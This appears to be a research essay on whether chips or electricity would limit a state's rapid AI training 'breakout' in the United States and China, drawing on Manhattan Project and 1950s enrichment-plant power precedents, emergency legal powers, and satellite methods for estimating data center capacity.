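Epoch AI reported in November 2026 that demand for AI chips still exceeded supply. This suggests that most large buyers didn't have idle chips, because they would probably have ordered fewer new ones if they did. But a company might keep ordering chips it can't yet use to avoid losing its place in line.

Epoch AI estimates that the computing capacity of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. Because chips are becoming about 40 percent more efficient each year, the power needed to run each quarter's chips grows about 1.8-fold a year. The slowdown could have occurred because Nvidia could not make more chips or because its customers could not plug them in.

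The memory shortage is clearer evidence that electricity is not the only constraint. Nvidia gets about half of the world's high-bandwidth memory (HBM), yet Epoch AI reports that Nvidia is reducing the memory specifications of its 2027 flagship chip because memory is scarce and expensive. Nvidia would have little reason to do this if its customers lacked only electricity. The shortage may last until at least late 2027, so it could also slow an American breakout that needed new chips.

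Chip packaging is another possible limit. Manufacturers mount processors and HBM on a shared base, called an interposer, with thousands of tiny connections between them. In 2023 TSMC's chairman, Mark Liu, blamed the shortage of AI processors on a lack of packaging capacity, not on a lack of capacity to make the processors themselves. TSMC plans to increase its maximum package size about 2.5-fold between 2026 and 2028. Larger packages hold more computing power, but they are harder to assemble, and a single failure wastes more silicon and memory. Packaging could therefore become a bottleneck again, although memory seems to be the more serious shortage in 2026.

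### Is the American power shortage overstated?

Epoch AI's *Is almost everyone wrong about America's AI power problem?* (2025) argues that a lack of power will delay American data centers by months, not years. It responds to the popular claim that China will win the AI race because it can build power stations and America can't. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had made that claim a month earlier.

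Epoch AI thinks American power supply stopped growing mainly because demand did. Inflation-adjusted electricity prices hardly changed for two decades, which suggests that customers were not competing for scarce power. Epoch AI expects suppliers to respond now that AI companies want much more power and can pay for it. It assumes AI will need about 100 GW by 2030 and looks at three main ways to provide it.

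The first is gas. GE Vernova and Siemens alone plan to make more than 200 GW of turbines by 2030. But they sell worldwide, and American customers account for only 20 to 40 percent of their revenue. Grid planners also count on only about 80 percent of a gas plant's capacity at peak times. If the American share stayed the same, the United States would get 32 to 64 GW of dependable capacity, and AI companies would have to compete with other buyers for it. Epoch AI expects them to outbid many of those buyers.

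Solar could add another 200 GW over five years, which Epoch AI counts as 40 GW for data centers. Flexible connections could free up 76 GW of existing capacity. According to Epoch AI, data centers would only have to reduce their power use, not shut down, during about 85 hours a year. Larger reductions, totaling 1 percent of annual use, could free up 126 GW. Epoch AI concedes that these estimates may be too optimistic because nobody has tried flexible connections on such a scale.

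Other researchers disagree. CSIS had already argued that the United States has effectively no spare capacity, so every new gigawatt of data centers needs a new gigawatt of dependable generation in the same region. The disagreement is mostly about flexibility, since CSIS is describing capacity during the hours of highest demand.

A second objection is that the turbines will arrive too late. CSIS estimated that a gas plant with equipment ordered in 2025 was unlikely to run before 2030. Epoch AI answers such concerns by pointing to smaller turbines, which can be running 18 to 24 months after they are ordered. xAI was even faster because it rented turbines, but the rental supply is small.

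Works in Progress raises the third objection, that the main constraint is connecting data centers and power stations to the grid. Local politics may lengthen the delays. Jamison (2026), in *Power, Politics, and the Changing Geography of America's Data Centers*, expects the 2026 elections to push developers to less suitable places, where they will wait longer for electricity. An Atlantic Council analysis, summarized in EconoTimes' *U.S. AI Leadership Hinges on Grid Expansion as Power Costs Rise* (December 2026), still treats power supply as decisive for American leadership in AI.

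Construction records since Epoch AI wrote its article partly support its claim of "months, not years". Colossus 2 and Abilene reached 1 GW about four months later than Epoch AI had forecast, while Project Jupiter in New Mexico may be years late. The claim is fair for rich developers at good sites, but less convincing for the country as a whole, because many projects are competing for those sites.

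### Policy, demand and finance

Comparing only two countries can't isolate the effect of electricity, because China and the United States differ in many other ways. Some of China's chip shortage is its own choice. Tom's Hardware reports that Beijing has told Chinese technology companies to use Nvidia hardware only in their overseas operations. The comparison therefore doesn't show how many chips China would have if it bought everything Washington allowed.

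Government policy also affects where Chinese data centers are built. Under a plan called "Eastern Data, Western Computing", the state has encouraged companies to build in western regions with plentiful energy (Hanso 2025). The examples of Horinger and Ulanqab may therefore overstate how easy it is to get electricity near Shanghai or Shenzhen.

Demand for AI computing may also be lower in China than in the United States. *China or US, who has the ticket to the finals* (Li, 2026) reports that a cluster of 100,000 Chinese chips in Zhengzhou could meet 5 to 10 percent of the country's demand for running AI models. Meeting all of that demand would then take one or two million such chips, about as many as Huawei makes in a year. The 5 to 10 percent figure comes from a state newspaper and leaves out training. It is also hard to reconcile with Huawei's inability to fill its orders, unless much of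 the demand is for training or future growth.

Money is the other large difference. The Carnegie Endowment expects the biggest American technology companies to spend roughly $670 billion on computing in 2026, about 2 percent of GDP. In June, Epoch AI calculated that five of them would soon be investing more cash than their operations generated. If lenders lost confidence, American growth could slow even with enough chips and power. A government attempting a breakout would be less exposed to this risk because it would not need to make a profit.

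### The binding constraint by country and period

In China, chips are very likely to remain the binding constraint until at least 2028, and probably until 2030. Epoch AI considers an optimistic case in which Huawei makes chips equivalent to 12 to 18 million H100s in 2030. At Horinger's present efficiency, those chips would need 25 to 38 GW of IT power. China could probably supply that with about a year of new power plant construction at the 2025 rate, even if all of it were solar.

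Spare generating capacity would not help China much in the near term. The 10^28 FLOP training run would take 1.35 million H100-equivalents, and China had only about 1.6 million in early 2026, including chips that companies were using for other work. A rival worried about a Chinese breakout would learn more from tracking memory and chip imports than from counting power stations.

The United States could do the same run with about an eighth of the computing capacity it had in early 2026. Most of those chips already had power, so neither chips nor electricity would seriously hinder a single run of that size. A larger expansion in 2026 and 2027 requires more of both, but memory supply limits how many new chips the country can get, and waits for power delay the sites that can use them.

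Power could become a tighter limit than chips around 2028. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to produce nearly 100 million H100-equivalents that year. If efficiency improves by 40 percent a year from the level at Colossus 2, those chips will need about 42 GW of IT power, of which the United States would need 32 GW if it had three-quarters of the chips. SemiAnalysis expects the American grid to gain only 15 to 20 GW of dependable capacity a year, so on-site generation and flexible connections would have to cover the rest.

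The result depends heavily on how efficient the new chips are. Nvidia claims its Rubin generation does 5.4 times as much computing per megawatt as Blackwell. If that held for training, the American share would need only about 12 GW, and the grid might be able to keep up.

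## Precedents and legal powers: how fast a state could redirect electricity

A company that needs electricity has to wait for a grid connection or bring its own generators, but a government can also order utilities to send power where it wants and underwrite power stations that no private customer would pay for. The United States underwrote several for its nuclear weapons program, which used enormous amounts of electricity to enrich uranium.

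### Oak Ridge, 1943 to 1945

The planners of the wartime atomic bomb project expected electricity to be their plants' main need. According to History Associates' *History of the Production Complex* (1987), a study for the Department of Energy, they wanted a site with 150 MW of dependable power by the end of 1943. Officials at TVA, the federal power company, recommended the Knoxville area, and in September 1942 the project's new head, General Leslie Groves, chose Oak Ridge. He put the main plutonium reactors elsewhere, partly because they would have competed with the Oak Ridge plants for labor and electricity.

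Oak Ridge used about 200 million kilowatt-hours in August 1945, the peak month, according to wartime records that Reed checked in *Kilowatts to Kilotons*. That is an average of 269 MW, or 0.9 percent of national generation. Kenneth Nichols, the Army engineer who oversaw the site, put its share much higher, at one-seventh of all the electricity generated in the United States, and a sign there, the National Park Service's *Oak Ridge Wayside*, still gives his figure. Reed suspects that Nichols was thinking of TVA's capacity, since the site's lines could carry about an eighth of it.

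TVA could supply this much because it was growing fast. Its capacity rose from 1,493 MW in November 1942 to 2,507 MW in August 1945, and the increase was more than three times what Oak Ridge could draw.

The project also built its own 238 MW coal power station for K-25, one of the enrichment plants, because engineers did not yet know what frequency of current the plant's compressors would need. According to the K-25 History Center's *Power House Area / S-50*, construction began on June 1, 1943, and the first turbine was in service by April 15, 1944, ten and a half months later. While K-25 had technical trouble, the Army used the station's spare steam to run S-50, another enrichment plant added in the summer of 1944.

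### The power stations of the 1950s

The next expansion was much larger. After the Korean War began, the Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency that had taken over the weapons program, looked for a second enrichment site. It wanted an area where existing or planned power stations could supply 330 MW immediately, with room for another 750 to 1,000 MW. It considered only government-owned land, which it expected to save up to six months. History Associates record that the Commission approved Paducah, Kentucky, nine days after President Truman authorized the expansion in October 1950.

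In January 1951, TVA authorized the first four units of a new coal plant near the Paducah enrichment plant. According to TVA's *Shawnee Fossil Plant*, the first unit started in April 1953, 27 months after authorization, and the tenth in October 1956. The enrichment plant had begun production in 1952, so it must have run on power from other stations at first. Strikes and a shortage of housing for construction workers delayed the enrichment plant more than its electricity supply did.

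The Commission's third enrichment plant, near Portsmouth, Ohio, is the clearest case of a government getting dedicated power stations quickly. A group of utilities formed the Ohio Valley Electric Corporation on October 1, 1952, and two weeks later the company signed a 25-year contract with the Commission. It built two coal plants with a combined capacity of 2,390 MW, then the largest that private industry had ever built. Both started in 1955. The last of their 11 units entered commercial operation on March 13, 1956, 41 months after the contract was signed and ahead of schedule, according to the Atomic Energy Commission.

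The Department of Energy's *Portsmouth Plant History* records that builders finished the enrichment plant in the same month, six months early. The plant ran partly on interim power until the new stations could carry its load. Interim power cost 0.5 to 0.6 cents per kilowatt-hour, compared with less than 0.4 cents for power from the new stations.

The two stations added an average of about 58 MW a month between contract and completion. Colossus 2, which passed 1 GW in 16 months, added about 62 MW a month, largely with rented turbines. So a rich company in 2026 got power about as fast as the US government did in the 1950s.

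The utilities could build on this scale because the government carried the risk. The enrichment program's contracts required the government to pay for reserved power even if it went unused (GAO, *Data on DOE's Uranium Enrichment Power Contracts and the Cost of Power*, 1983). When demand for enrichment fell short of forecasts, the government faced charges of about $254 million over three years for TVA electricity it never took. A state attempting a breakout would probably accept similar waste.

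Richard Rhodes's *Dark Sun*, a history of the hydrogen bomb, puts the Commission's share of American electricity at 6.7 percent by 1957. The Commission took more than six years to reach that share. American utilities generated roughly 630 billion kilowatt-hours in 1957, so the Commission was using nearly 5 GW on average. The contracts that GAO describes came to 5.8 GW for 1983, before reductions. The same 6.7 percent share of American electricity today would be about 30 GW, as much as all the AI chips sold worldwide by the end of 2025 would need.

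### What has changed since the 1950s

The Ohio Valley stations predate the National Environmental Policy Act and the modern Clean Air Act, both from 1970. State governments also have most of the authority over new power stations and retail electricity, as CSIS points out, and some transmission lines that PJM has approved are stuck in state permitting. Local politics affected siting in the 1950s too. Portsmouth was the Commission's third choice. In 1952 it gave up on Louisville after businesses and civic groups objected, and on Cincinnati after unions there demanded double pay for second shifts.

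Equipment is probably a bigger obstacle now than permits. According to CSIS, builders can finish a gas plant in as little as a year once they have the turbines, so a government that took over another buyer's turbines could skip most of the wait. American companies once built gas plants much faster than they do now. They added more than 220 GW of gas capacity between 2001 and 2005.

The grid has little spare capacity at peak times but more in other hours. According to CSIS, the 188 GW coal fleet produced only 42 percent of its potential output in 2023, but 70 percent of the fleet is at least 40 years old and might not withstand much heavier use.

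Some of the power plants that supplied the Commission are still running. The Ohio Valley Electric Corporation's two plants have served ordinary utilities since 2003, and nine of Shawnee's ten units still operate. Together they have about 3.6 GW of capacity that a government could redirect, although other customers would need replacement power at peak times. The grid connections at the old enrichment plants are less useful. Paducah now needs only about 12 MW, and the Department of Energy has taken the site's last old switchyard out of service.

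### A 5 GW project as a share of national load

The most important change since the war is that the American grid is about 15 times larger, so the government can redirect much more power without most people noticing. According to CSIS, data centers used 176 billion kilowatt-hours in 2023, or 4.4 percent of American demand, which implies total demand of about 4,000 billion kilowatt-hours. China's National Energy Administration reported total demand of about 10,400 billion kilowatt-hours for 2025.

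| | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity used in a year | 4,000 billion kWh | 10,400 billion kWh |
| Average load | 457 GW | about 1,190 GW |
| Share taken by a 5 GW project | 1.1% | 0.4% |

A 5 GW project today would take only a slightly larger share of American electricity than Oak Ridge did in August 1945. The same project would have taken about 16 percent in 1945.

National averages understate the difficulty because the power has to reach particular places. In Texas, 5 GW is about 6 percent of the grid's record demand, and few single sites could receive that much without new lines. A government could reduce transmission delays by dividing the project among perhaps ten linked sites next to existing power stations.

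### American emergency powers

Section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act is the most direct legal tool. In wartime, or in an emergency that the energy secretary declares, it lets the secretary order power stations to run and utilities to deliver electricity or make temporary connections. The grounds for an emergency include "a sudden increase in the demand for electric energy", which an administration could try to apply to a breakout. An order that conflicts with environmental law lasts at most 90 days, but the secretary can renew it.

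The Department of Energy has used this power mainly to keep old plants open. In May 2025 it ordered the 1.4 GW Campbell coal plant in Michigan to keep running, eight days before the owner planned to close it, and it renewed the order that August and November. Michigan's attorney general challenged the order in court. CSIS doubted that such orders would be needed widely, because rising demand was already leading owners to keep coal plants open. Every plant that stays open helps data centers, because utilities can then use new power stations to supply new customers rather than to replace old plants.

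During a winter storm in January 2026, the department used section 202(c) to let ERCOT make data centers and other large sites run their backup generators, which left more grid power for everyone else. In a breakout, the government could use the same authority to make other large customers free up grid power for AI.

The Defense Production Act of 1950 is better suited to equipment shortages. It lets the president allocate materials, services and facilities for national defense and require companies to fill defense orders first. The president could use it to move a government project to the front of the queue for transformers and turbines, at least at factories in the United States. In January 2001 President Clinton used the act to make gas suppliers keep selling to a California utility that was running out of money. In 2022 President Biden declared transformers essential to national defense,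 which allowed federal spending on new production, but buyers were still waiting years for the largest ones in 2026. The act's main powers expire unless Congress periodically renews them.

Federal land gives the government sites that local zoning boards generally can't block. In January 2025 President Biden told three departments to find federal sites for data centers, and that July, under President Trump, the Department of Energy picked four: Idaho National Laboratory, Savannah River, Oak Ridge and Paducah. Oak Ridge and Paducah are former uranium enrichment sites. But land was rarely the slowest input to obtain, and CSIS argues that federal sites will attract developers only if they also get power quickly.

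These powers can free up electricity within days but don't provide new substations, so the fastest targets would be customers that already have large connections. In 2024 the Energy Information Administration estimated that cryptocurrency mines used 0.6 to 2.3 percent of American electricity, equivalent to 2.7 to 10.5 GW. A government could take over their substations, though it would have to add better buildings and cooling for AI chips. Aluminum smelters and closed factories have similar connections.

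A state could also redirect electricity from a nuclear plant that already supplies the grid. CSIS thinks building data centers beside existing reactors in PJM's area would get them power much sooner. The rest of the grid would lose the reactor's electricity as if it had suddenly closed, and electricity prices would rise. FERC rejected one such arrangement at the Susquehanna plant in Pennsylvania on narrow technical grounds. In a breakout, the government might accept the higher prices, but it would need several large reactors to supply 5 GW.

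With these options, a determined American government could probably power 5 GW of new computers in one to two years. This rough guess assumes that the government diverts transformers from other buyers, spreads the project over several sites, and either wins the lawsuits or finishes before they are decided. Colossus got its first 150 MW substation in less than a year, but its site was next to a power station.

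### How China rations electricity

The Chinese government needs fewer special powers to redirect electricity. State companies own almost all of the grid, and their dispatch centers decide which power stations run. Under a policy called "orderly power use", local governments keep lists of the factories they would cut off first in a shortage.

Chinese authorities have used these lists on a large scale. In September 2021 a coal shortage led about 20 provinces to ration electricity, and many factories closed for days at a time. In August 2022 a drought cut hydropower in Sichuan, and the province told industrial users in 19 of its 21 cities and prefectures to stop production for six days, then extended the order. Foxconn, Toyota and the battery maker CATL stopped work at plants there.

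In both cases officials were mainly protecting households during a shortage rather than freeing up power for a favored project. But they could use the same procedure to cut power to a few factories and supply a data center, and a 5 GW project would take only 0.4 percent of the national load. Such an order would still not get power to a site without strong enough lines. China's ability to ration electricity also does little to shorten its breakout time as long as chips are its binding constraint.

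### Switching existing computers to training

The quickest way to power a training run is to use computers that already have electricity. IFP, an American think tank, found that an about equal split of computing between training and inference seemed most efficient for companies. If companies follow that split, about half of each country's AI capacity serves users and could be switched to training in a breakout.

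The table compares that half with the 1.35 million H100-equivalents that would be needed to complete the 10^28 run in 100 days using 8-bit. That run would be about 20 times as large as Grok 4's training run.

| | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Total AI capacity, early 2026 (H100-equivalents) | 11 million | 1.6 million |
| Share of the total needed for 100 days | 12% | 84% |
| Length of the run on the half that serves users | about 25 days | about 170 days |

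The American government might need only one site. Colossus 2 has about 1.1 million H100-equivalents, enough to finish the run in just under four months. The government would have to displace the current users, and refunding Anthropic's payments to xAI for four months would cost about $5 billion, less than a sixth of the cost of building a 1 GW data center.

China would have a much harder time. It would need 11 sites as large as VNET's in Ulanqab and seems to have only about three of roughly that size. If its chips reached only 20 percent utilization, the training run would take almost a year on half of China's capacity.

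When the chips are scattered, the network between them, rather than power, can become the main limit. The largest cloud companies already have private fiber networks between their data centers, but according to IFP, training across several campuses would require them to expand those networks substantially in some regions. Laying new fiber also takes time, so a state that had not prepared its network would do better to use its few largest sites.

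Inference sites may also need internal changes to be used for training. Their owners may have installed slower connections between racks, since most user requests need only a small group of chips. Older and newer chips don't work well together in one training run, because the fast ones have to wait for the slow ones. Sudden swings in power use during training could damage generators at a site without enough batteries. These problems matter less for reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which the model attempts many tasks and learns from its scores. Most of the computing in that stage goes into producing the attempts, which is much like serving users.

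A breakout would need more computing than the final run alone. If experiments and failed attempts took four times as much as that run, doing all of it in 100 days would take 6.75 million H100-equivalents, or 61 percent of American capacity. To free that much, the government would have to take over more than a few sites, and either shut down most services for users or leave companies almost nothing for their own training.

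American companies own the chips or rent them under contract, so the government would need their cooperation or a legal order. The Defense Production Act might authorize one, because it covers services and facilities and protects companies from damages when they break other contracts to comply. President Biden used the act in 2023 to make developers report their largest training runs, but reporting a run demands far less of a company than giving up a data center. Owners would probably sue. China's government could pressure companies more directly, though many of their chips are already used for work it considers important.

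Losing AI services would also harm users and businesses. More than a billion people use AI, and many companies now depend on it for programming and customer service. AI developers also use their own models to write code and run experiments, so cutting inference too far would slow the research that the breakout depends on. IFP suggests that the government could instead reserve new power for training and let inference move abroad. This would harm users less, but the state would have to wait for the new power.

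### How much the shortcuts weaken the power limit

Electricity should not affect American breakout time for a single training run of 10^28 operations. A government could probably take control of enough chips that are already running in weeks or a few months. Most of that time would go on legal orders, moving users elsewhere, and preparing the software and networks.

Power and grid connections become a limit again when the state wants more computing than it already has. A training run of 10^29 operations in 100 days would need 13.5 million H100-equivalents, more than the American total in early 2026. On Blackwell chips it would draw about 14 GW, or 3 percent of average American load. The state could free up that much electricity by issuing emergency orders to cut off other users, but connecting it to new data centers would probably take at least the one to two years needed for a 5 GW project.

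An expansion of 30 GW would be closer to what the Atomic Energy Commission did in the 1950s. A modern government might finish in less than six years by taking power from other users while it built new stations. It would also need about 27 million H100-equivalents at Abilene's efficiency, more than Nvidia will make in 2026. The memory shortage could delay the chips for longer than the grid delayed the power.

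## Satellite and permit studies: what a known site's power reveals

A rival can see the equipment that powers and cools a data center, but not the chips inside. The CIA had a similar problem in the 1950s, when it wanted to know how much bomb material the Soviet Union was making. An enrichment plant's output is proportional to the electricity it uses, so the agency tried to estimate how much electricity the Soviet plants used.

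### A censored photograph of the Urals grid

In *The Decryption of a Picture*, an article the CIA originally kept secret, Lowenhaupt (1967) describes how a colleague, Charles Reeves, did this from a magazine photograph. Reeves, who had once controlled the flow of electricity around Boston, noticed the photograph in the Soviet magazine *Ogonyok* in August 1958. It showed the control room of the power grid in the Urals, where the Soviet Union had several atomic plants. A diagram on the wall showed the region's main power stations, substations and lines, but censors had taped over the names and meters.

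Reeves identified the stations one at a time. He knew how the outgoing lines were arranged at the Kama hydroelectric station from a diagram in a Soviet trade journal, and a large panel in one corner had the same arrangement. Soviet publications also named the substation where the lines from Kama ended, so he could label that substation and then others connected to it. A British delegation had seen five generators at one power station and eight at another, and the panels he had matched to them showed five and eight dots.

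Some lines ran off the edge of the picture. According to a Soviet book, one of these ran 102 miles from a northern power station "to Sverdlovsk", the regional capital. Reeves measured 102 miles along the railroad and arrived at the enrichment plant instead. He also used about a hundred Soviet articles, reports from returned prisoners of war and pictures taken from balloons. In April 1959, eight months after finding the photograph, he estimated that the enrichment plant received 1,000 MW, plus or minus 15 percent, about half as much as Oak Ridge.

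A U-2 spy plane photographed the plant that July. Analysts concluded from the photographs that Reeves's estimate was about 10 percent too high, which was within his margin of error. Their own figure was also an estimate, but it was based on much better evidence. Clouds hid the plutonium reactors at Kyshtym, so analysts could not use the flight to check his less certain estimate of 150 MW for that site.

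Even a clear photograph of an atomic plant could take skilled analysts months to interpret, because Soviet engineers had designed their own plants instead of copying American ones. In *Mission to Birch Woods*, Lowenhaupt recalls expecting a good picture to settle such questions quickly.

By 1961 the CIA was mapping the same grid from satellite film. The National Photographic Interpretation Center's *Electric Power in the Ural Region, USSR* (1961) put the region's generating capacity at 6,500 MW, with up to 4,000 MW more planned or under construction. The center later corrected its map, which had wrongly shown a planned 220-kilovolt line as 400 or 500 kilovolts.

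Reeves had one advantage over an analyst studying data centers today, because the CIA knew what the enrichment plant made and could compare it with an American plant that did the same job. A megawatt at a data center can support very different amounts of computing, depending on the chips.

### From cooling fans to chips

Epoch AI uses five steps to estimate a data center's computing capacity from the outside. According to its *Methodology*, researchers usually find a site through news reports, company announcements or older databases. If they know only the county, they search satellite images for the buildings. For example, after the New York Times reported Amazon data centers in Mississippi, the researchers found them by looking for buildings like those Amazon had built in Indiana. Cooling equipment, rows of backup generators and a substation, all close together, distinguish a data center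 from a warehouse or factory.

The researchers then identify the type of cooling equipment and count the units and their fans, preferably in images where each pixel covers 30 centimeters or less. Epoch AI's statistical model, built from the specifications of hundreds of cooling products, estimates how much heat each unit can remove. For a Google building in Omaha, Nebraska, with seven cooling towers that each have two 5.5-meter fans, the model estimated a total cooling capacity of 210.5 MW. A permit for the building listed a water flow of 144,480 gallons a minute, which corresponds to about 212 MW.

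The next step converts cooling capacity into electric power. Computers turn almost all their electricity into heat, so the two numbers are close. Epoch AI calculates IT power by dividing the cooling capacity by a small factor to exclude heat from power supplies and lighting. It then multiplies IT power by 1.2 for the largest cloud companies and by 1.4 for most others to get facility power.

Cooling equipment is often a better guide to a site's power than power equipment, because it has to be next to the computers, while the generators can be miles away. In August 2025, SemiAnalysis counted 119 chillers at Colossus 2 and estimated a cooling capacity of about 200 MW. Epoch AI got nearly the same result from a picture taken two weeks later. But the SemiAnalysis picture showed no substation or turbines, because xAI was generating its electricity across the state line.

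To estimate the number of chips from a site's power, the researchers need to know which chips it uses. If the company has not disclosed this, they infer it from estimates of what the owner was buying about three months before the building opened. Each building at Abilene has 103 megawatts of IT power. A Blackwell chip and its share of the other IT equipment use about 2.1 kilowatts, so a building holds about 50,000 chips, equivalent to 127,000 H100s.

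Finally, the researchers compare the result with permits and company statements. American data centers normally need an air permit for their diesel backup generators, and the application lists their number and size. Owners often buy enough backup to run the whole site, though this is becoming less common at the largest ones. For Abilene, six separate sources gave between 139 and 190 MW of facility power per building, and Epoch AI settled on 147 MW.

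### Errors and coverage

The cooling model could be off by a factor of two, mainly because the same equipment removes more heat when its fans run faster, and a satellite image doesn't show fan speed. The model's errors have been smaller in practice. When Epoch AI could compare the model with another estimate, such as one calculated from the number of chips, the model gave between 77 and 118 percent of that value. Epoch AI expects 80 percent of its estimates of IT power to be within a factor of 1.4 of the truth. If it estimated 500 MW, the true figure would probably be between about 360 and 700 MW.

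These tests make the model look somewhat better than it is, because Epoch AI adjusted it to fit the same reference data. Most of the sites are in the United States, where permits and company statements help correct mistakes. A state hiding a breakout would publish neither, although its rivals would have spies and better satellites.

The worst errors come from misidentifying what satellite images show. Epoch AI at first mistook the air-cooled condensers at Microsoft's Fairwater site for cooling towers and calculated 1.5 GW, far too much for a building of that size. Epoch AI's *Changelog* records another mistake at Meta's Prometheus site in Ohio. Researchers had assumed that one of the tent-like buildings was for AI and that five others held 129,000 H100 chips. After an industry expert corrected them, they cut their forecast for the finished site from 1.2 million to 1 million H100-equivalents.

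The model can also miss capacity. Amazon's standard data centers have no obvious fans on the outside but can hold tens of thousands of AI chips. Epoch AI expects this design to become less practical as chips draw more power in the same space.

When Epoch AI launched its database in November 2025, it covered 13 American sites with about 15 percent of the AI computing capacity delivered worldwide. By December 3, 2026, coverage had risen to an estimated 46 percent, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 30 to 79 percent. Much of the rest may be in sites smaller than 100 MW, so the total for a country's known sites is only a minimum estimate of its capacity. Satellite images are also less useful for finding unreported sites. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) notes that large transmission lines are easily visible in satellite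 images, but that aluminum smelters and desalination plants have them too.

### Ajman and Colossus

In May 2026 the Federation of American Scientists published a study of what satellite images could show at two known sites. One was a 100 MW data center in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates. Its developer, Khazna, announced in October 2024 that it had broken ground, and an image from the day before confirmed this. On April 21, 2025, Khazna said that the steel structures were complete. But an image from April 3 showed unfinished foundations, and the steel was only nearing completion in August.

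Khazna may have meant something else by "steel structures", but its original schedule was also unrealistic. The company first said the site would be operating by the third quarter of 2025, then moved completion of the first phase to December 2026. The images supported the later date. A rival that relied on the company's announcements would have expected the data center more than a year too early.

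The other site was xAI's first Colossus data center in Memphis. The local utility had published a picture marking one substation as 8 MW and another, not yet built, as 150 MW. A later image showed a third substation about the same size as the second, so the study's estimate of its capacity was also about 150 MW. This matched the utility's plans, but the utility had announced the extra 150 MW five months before the image was taken, so the figure was already public. The estimate also depended on the utility's figure for the second substation.

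Estimates based on cooling equipment were much less precise. Epoch AI's estimates for Colossus ranged from 200 to 500 MW, which the study considered consistent with a published capacity of 300 MW. The true figure is probably near the top of the range, because the 300 MW was what xAI had requested from the grid and the site also had its own turbines. Epoch AI's *Colossus 1* now puts the IT power alone at 340 MW, which implies about 410 to 480 MW with cooling and losses.

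Turbines are easier to count than chillers because they have large exhaust stacks. Campaigners sent an airplane over Colossus, and its photographs revealed 35 turbines. The study argues that a satellite could have revealed them too. By October 2025, satellite images showed only 12. An analyst who recognizes the turbine model can estimate generating capacity fairly well from a count.

### Heat from working equipment

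Ordinary images show what a company has installed but not whether it is switched on. When Buildings 3 and 4 at Abilene looked finished but were not yet running, one clue Epoch AI noticed was that fewer cars were parked beside them than beside the working buildings.

Thermal images could help because working equipment is warm. The British company SatVu sells images with a resolution of 3.5 meters. According to SatVu's *Thermal eyes on global data-centre expansion* (2026), these images show which chillers and substations are in use and can reveal, days or weeks before the owner announces it, that a data center has started operating. In its example, an image of a bitcoin mine in Rockdale, Texas, shows which transformers are carrying a load.

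SatVu is advertising to investors and gives no error rates. One of its executives told Payload, a space industry publication, that the images show "sort of what is happening underneath the structure". That claim is too strong, because the images show heat leaving a building but not what the computers inside are doing. The company also describes its monitoring as continuous, though a satellite can photograph a site only when it passes overhead. The Federation of American Scientists treats thermal imaging as a subject for future research. SatVu launched a new thermal satellite in March 2026, so better evidence may soon be available.

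### Signs of construction, in order

The Federation of American Scientists lists the signs in the order they normally appear: cleared land, the outline of the data hall, foundations, a steel frame, a roof, outer walls, then cooling equipment and substations, and finally testing and start-up. The study does not give the time between each sign and full power, but dates from Epoch AI and Cleanview make it possible to calculate this for Abilene.

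| Sign at Abilene | Date | Months before the first building was fully running | Months before the whole site was fully running |
|---|---|---|---|
| Land clearing | May 2024 | 16 | 29 |
| First building shell complete | December 2024 | 9 | 22 |
| Air permit application for the gas plant | January 2025 | 8 | 21 |
| Chillers in place at the first building | June 2025 | 3 | 16 |
| Second substation nearly complete | January 2026 | – | 9 |
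| Gas plant looks complete | March 2026 | – | 7 |
| Last buildings roofed | July 2026 | – | 3 |

The last column assumes that the final two buildings started on November 1, 2026, which is Epoch AI's estimate.

The table leaves out foundations and steel. At another Stargate site, in Milam County, Texas, foundation work began about three months after land clearing, and steel framing and roofing were under way after six months, according to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Milam*. If Abilene had followed the same timing, foundations would have appeared about 13 months before its first building was fully running, and steel about 10 months before. Milam itself may take much longer, as Epoch AI expects the whole site to be finished at the end of 2028, almost three years after the foundations appeared.

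The earliest signs of a data center are the hardest to interpret. A satellite image of the Ajman site from May 2024, five months before Khazna announced the project, shows two fenced construction yards and some storage units next to a housing development. Nothing in the image indicates that the site would become a data center. Cooling equipment is much more distinctive, but at Abilene it was in place on the first building only three months before that building was fully running.

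Abilene took longer than the 150 days that Epoch AI normally allows between a finished roof and a working building. Its first building took about nine months to go from a finished shell to full operation, and Building 4 took at least eight months from a finished roof. A rival using the 150-day rule would have expected the computers there too soon.

A state in a hurry could give its rivals much less warning. Colossus 2 used an existing warehouse, so satellites could not see foundations, a steel frame or a roof being built. Its first computers were running about eight months after land clearing began, and only two months after SemiAnalysis counted the chillers. Meta has put AI chips in large tents instead of waiting for permanent buildings. At one of its sites, the first structures appeared eight weeks after land clearing.

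SynMax's *Data Center Construction Trends* (2026) used weekly satellite images to time 138 American projects due in 2025. The median project was finished five months sooner than older planning estimates implied, and large sites were often built as fast as small ones. SynMax excluded data centers housed in tents from its median as outliers, but they may be more relevant than the median for predicting a breakout, because a government in a hurry would probably copy the fastest builders.

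The dates are approximate. Coarse satellite images are available about every three days in clear weather, but detailed images are sporadic, and Epoch AI's record of Abilene includes only five detailed images. An intelligence agency with its own satellites could probably date the signs more precisely.

### The number and type of chips

In late 2024 the researchers Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz argued that satellite images were of limited use for tracking the spread of computing power. As the Federation of American Scientists summarizes their argument, it is difficult to tell from an image how many chips a site has, what type they are and how much power they use. According to the study, ordinary satellite images can't show chips, but they can still verify construction and give a broad estimate of a site's capacity. The study also suggests that pictures taken before the roof goes on might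 show where the racks will stand.

Epoch AI's work since then has weakened the objection about power, at least for large sites with visible cooling. The objection about chips still holds. A building with 103 MW of IT power could contain any of these:

| Chips | Computing capacity in H100-equivalents |
|---|---|
| Nvidia Blackwell | 127,000 |
| Nvidia H100 | about 71,000 |
| Huawei chips, at Horinger's efficiency | about 49,000 |

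The largest figure is 2.6 times the smallest, though the building might look the same in all three cases. The same problem arises at real sites. Epoch AI estimates that Colossus's mixture of H100, H200 and Blackwell chips is equivalent to 276,000 H100s. If its 340 MW of IT power supplied only chips as efficient as Abilene's, it would have the equivalent of about 420,000 H100s.

Analysts narrow the range with information about who bought which chips. This works best for companies that buy openly from Nvidia, and would work less well for a state that had smuggled chips or taken them from private owners. Even at Horinger, where Epoch AI knew the owner and had estimates of its chip sales, the upper end of the confidence interval was almost four times the lower end.

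### Who uses the chips, and for what

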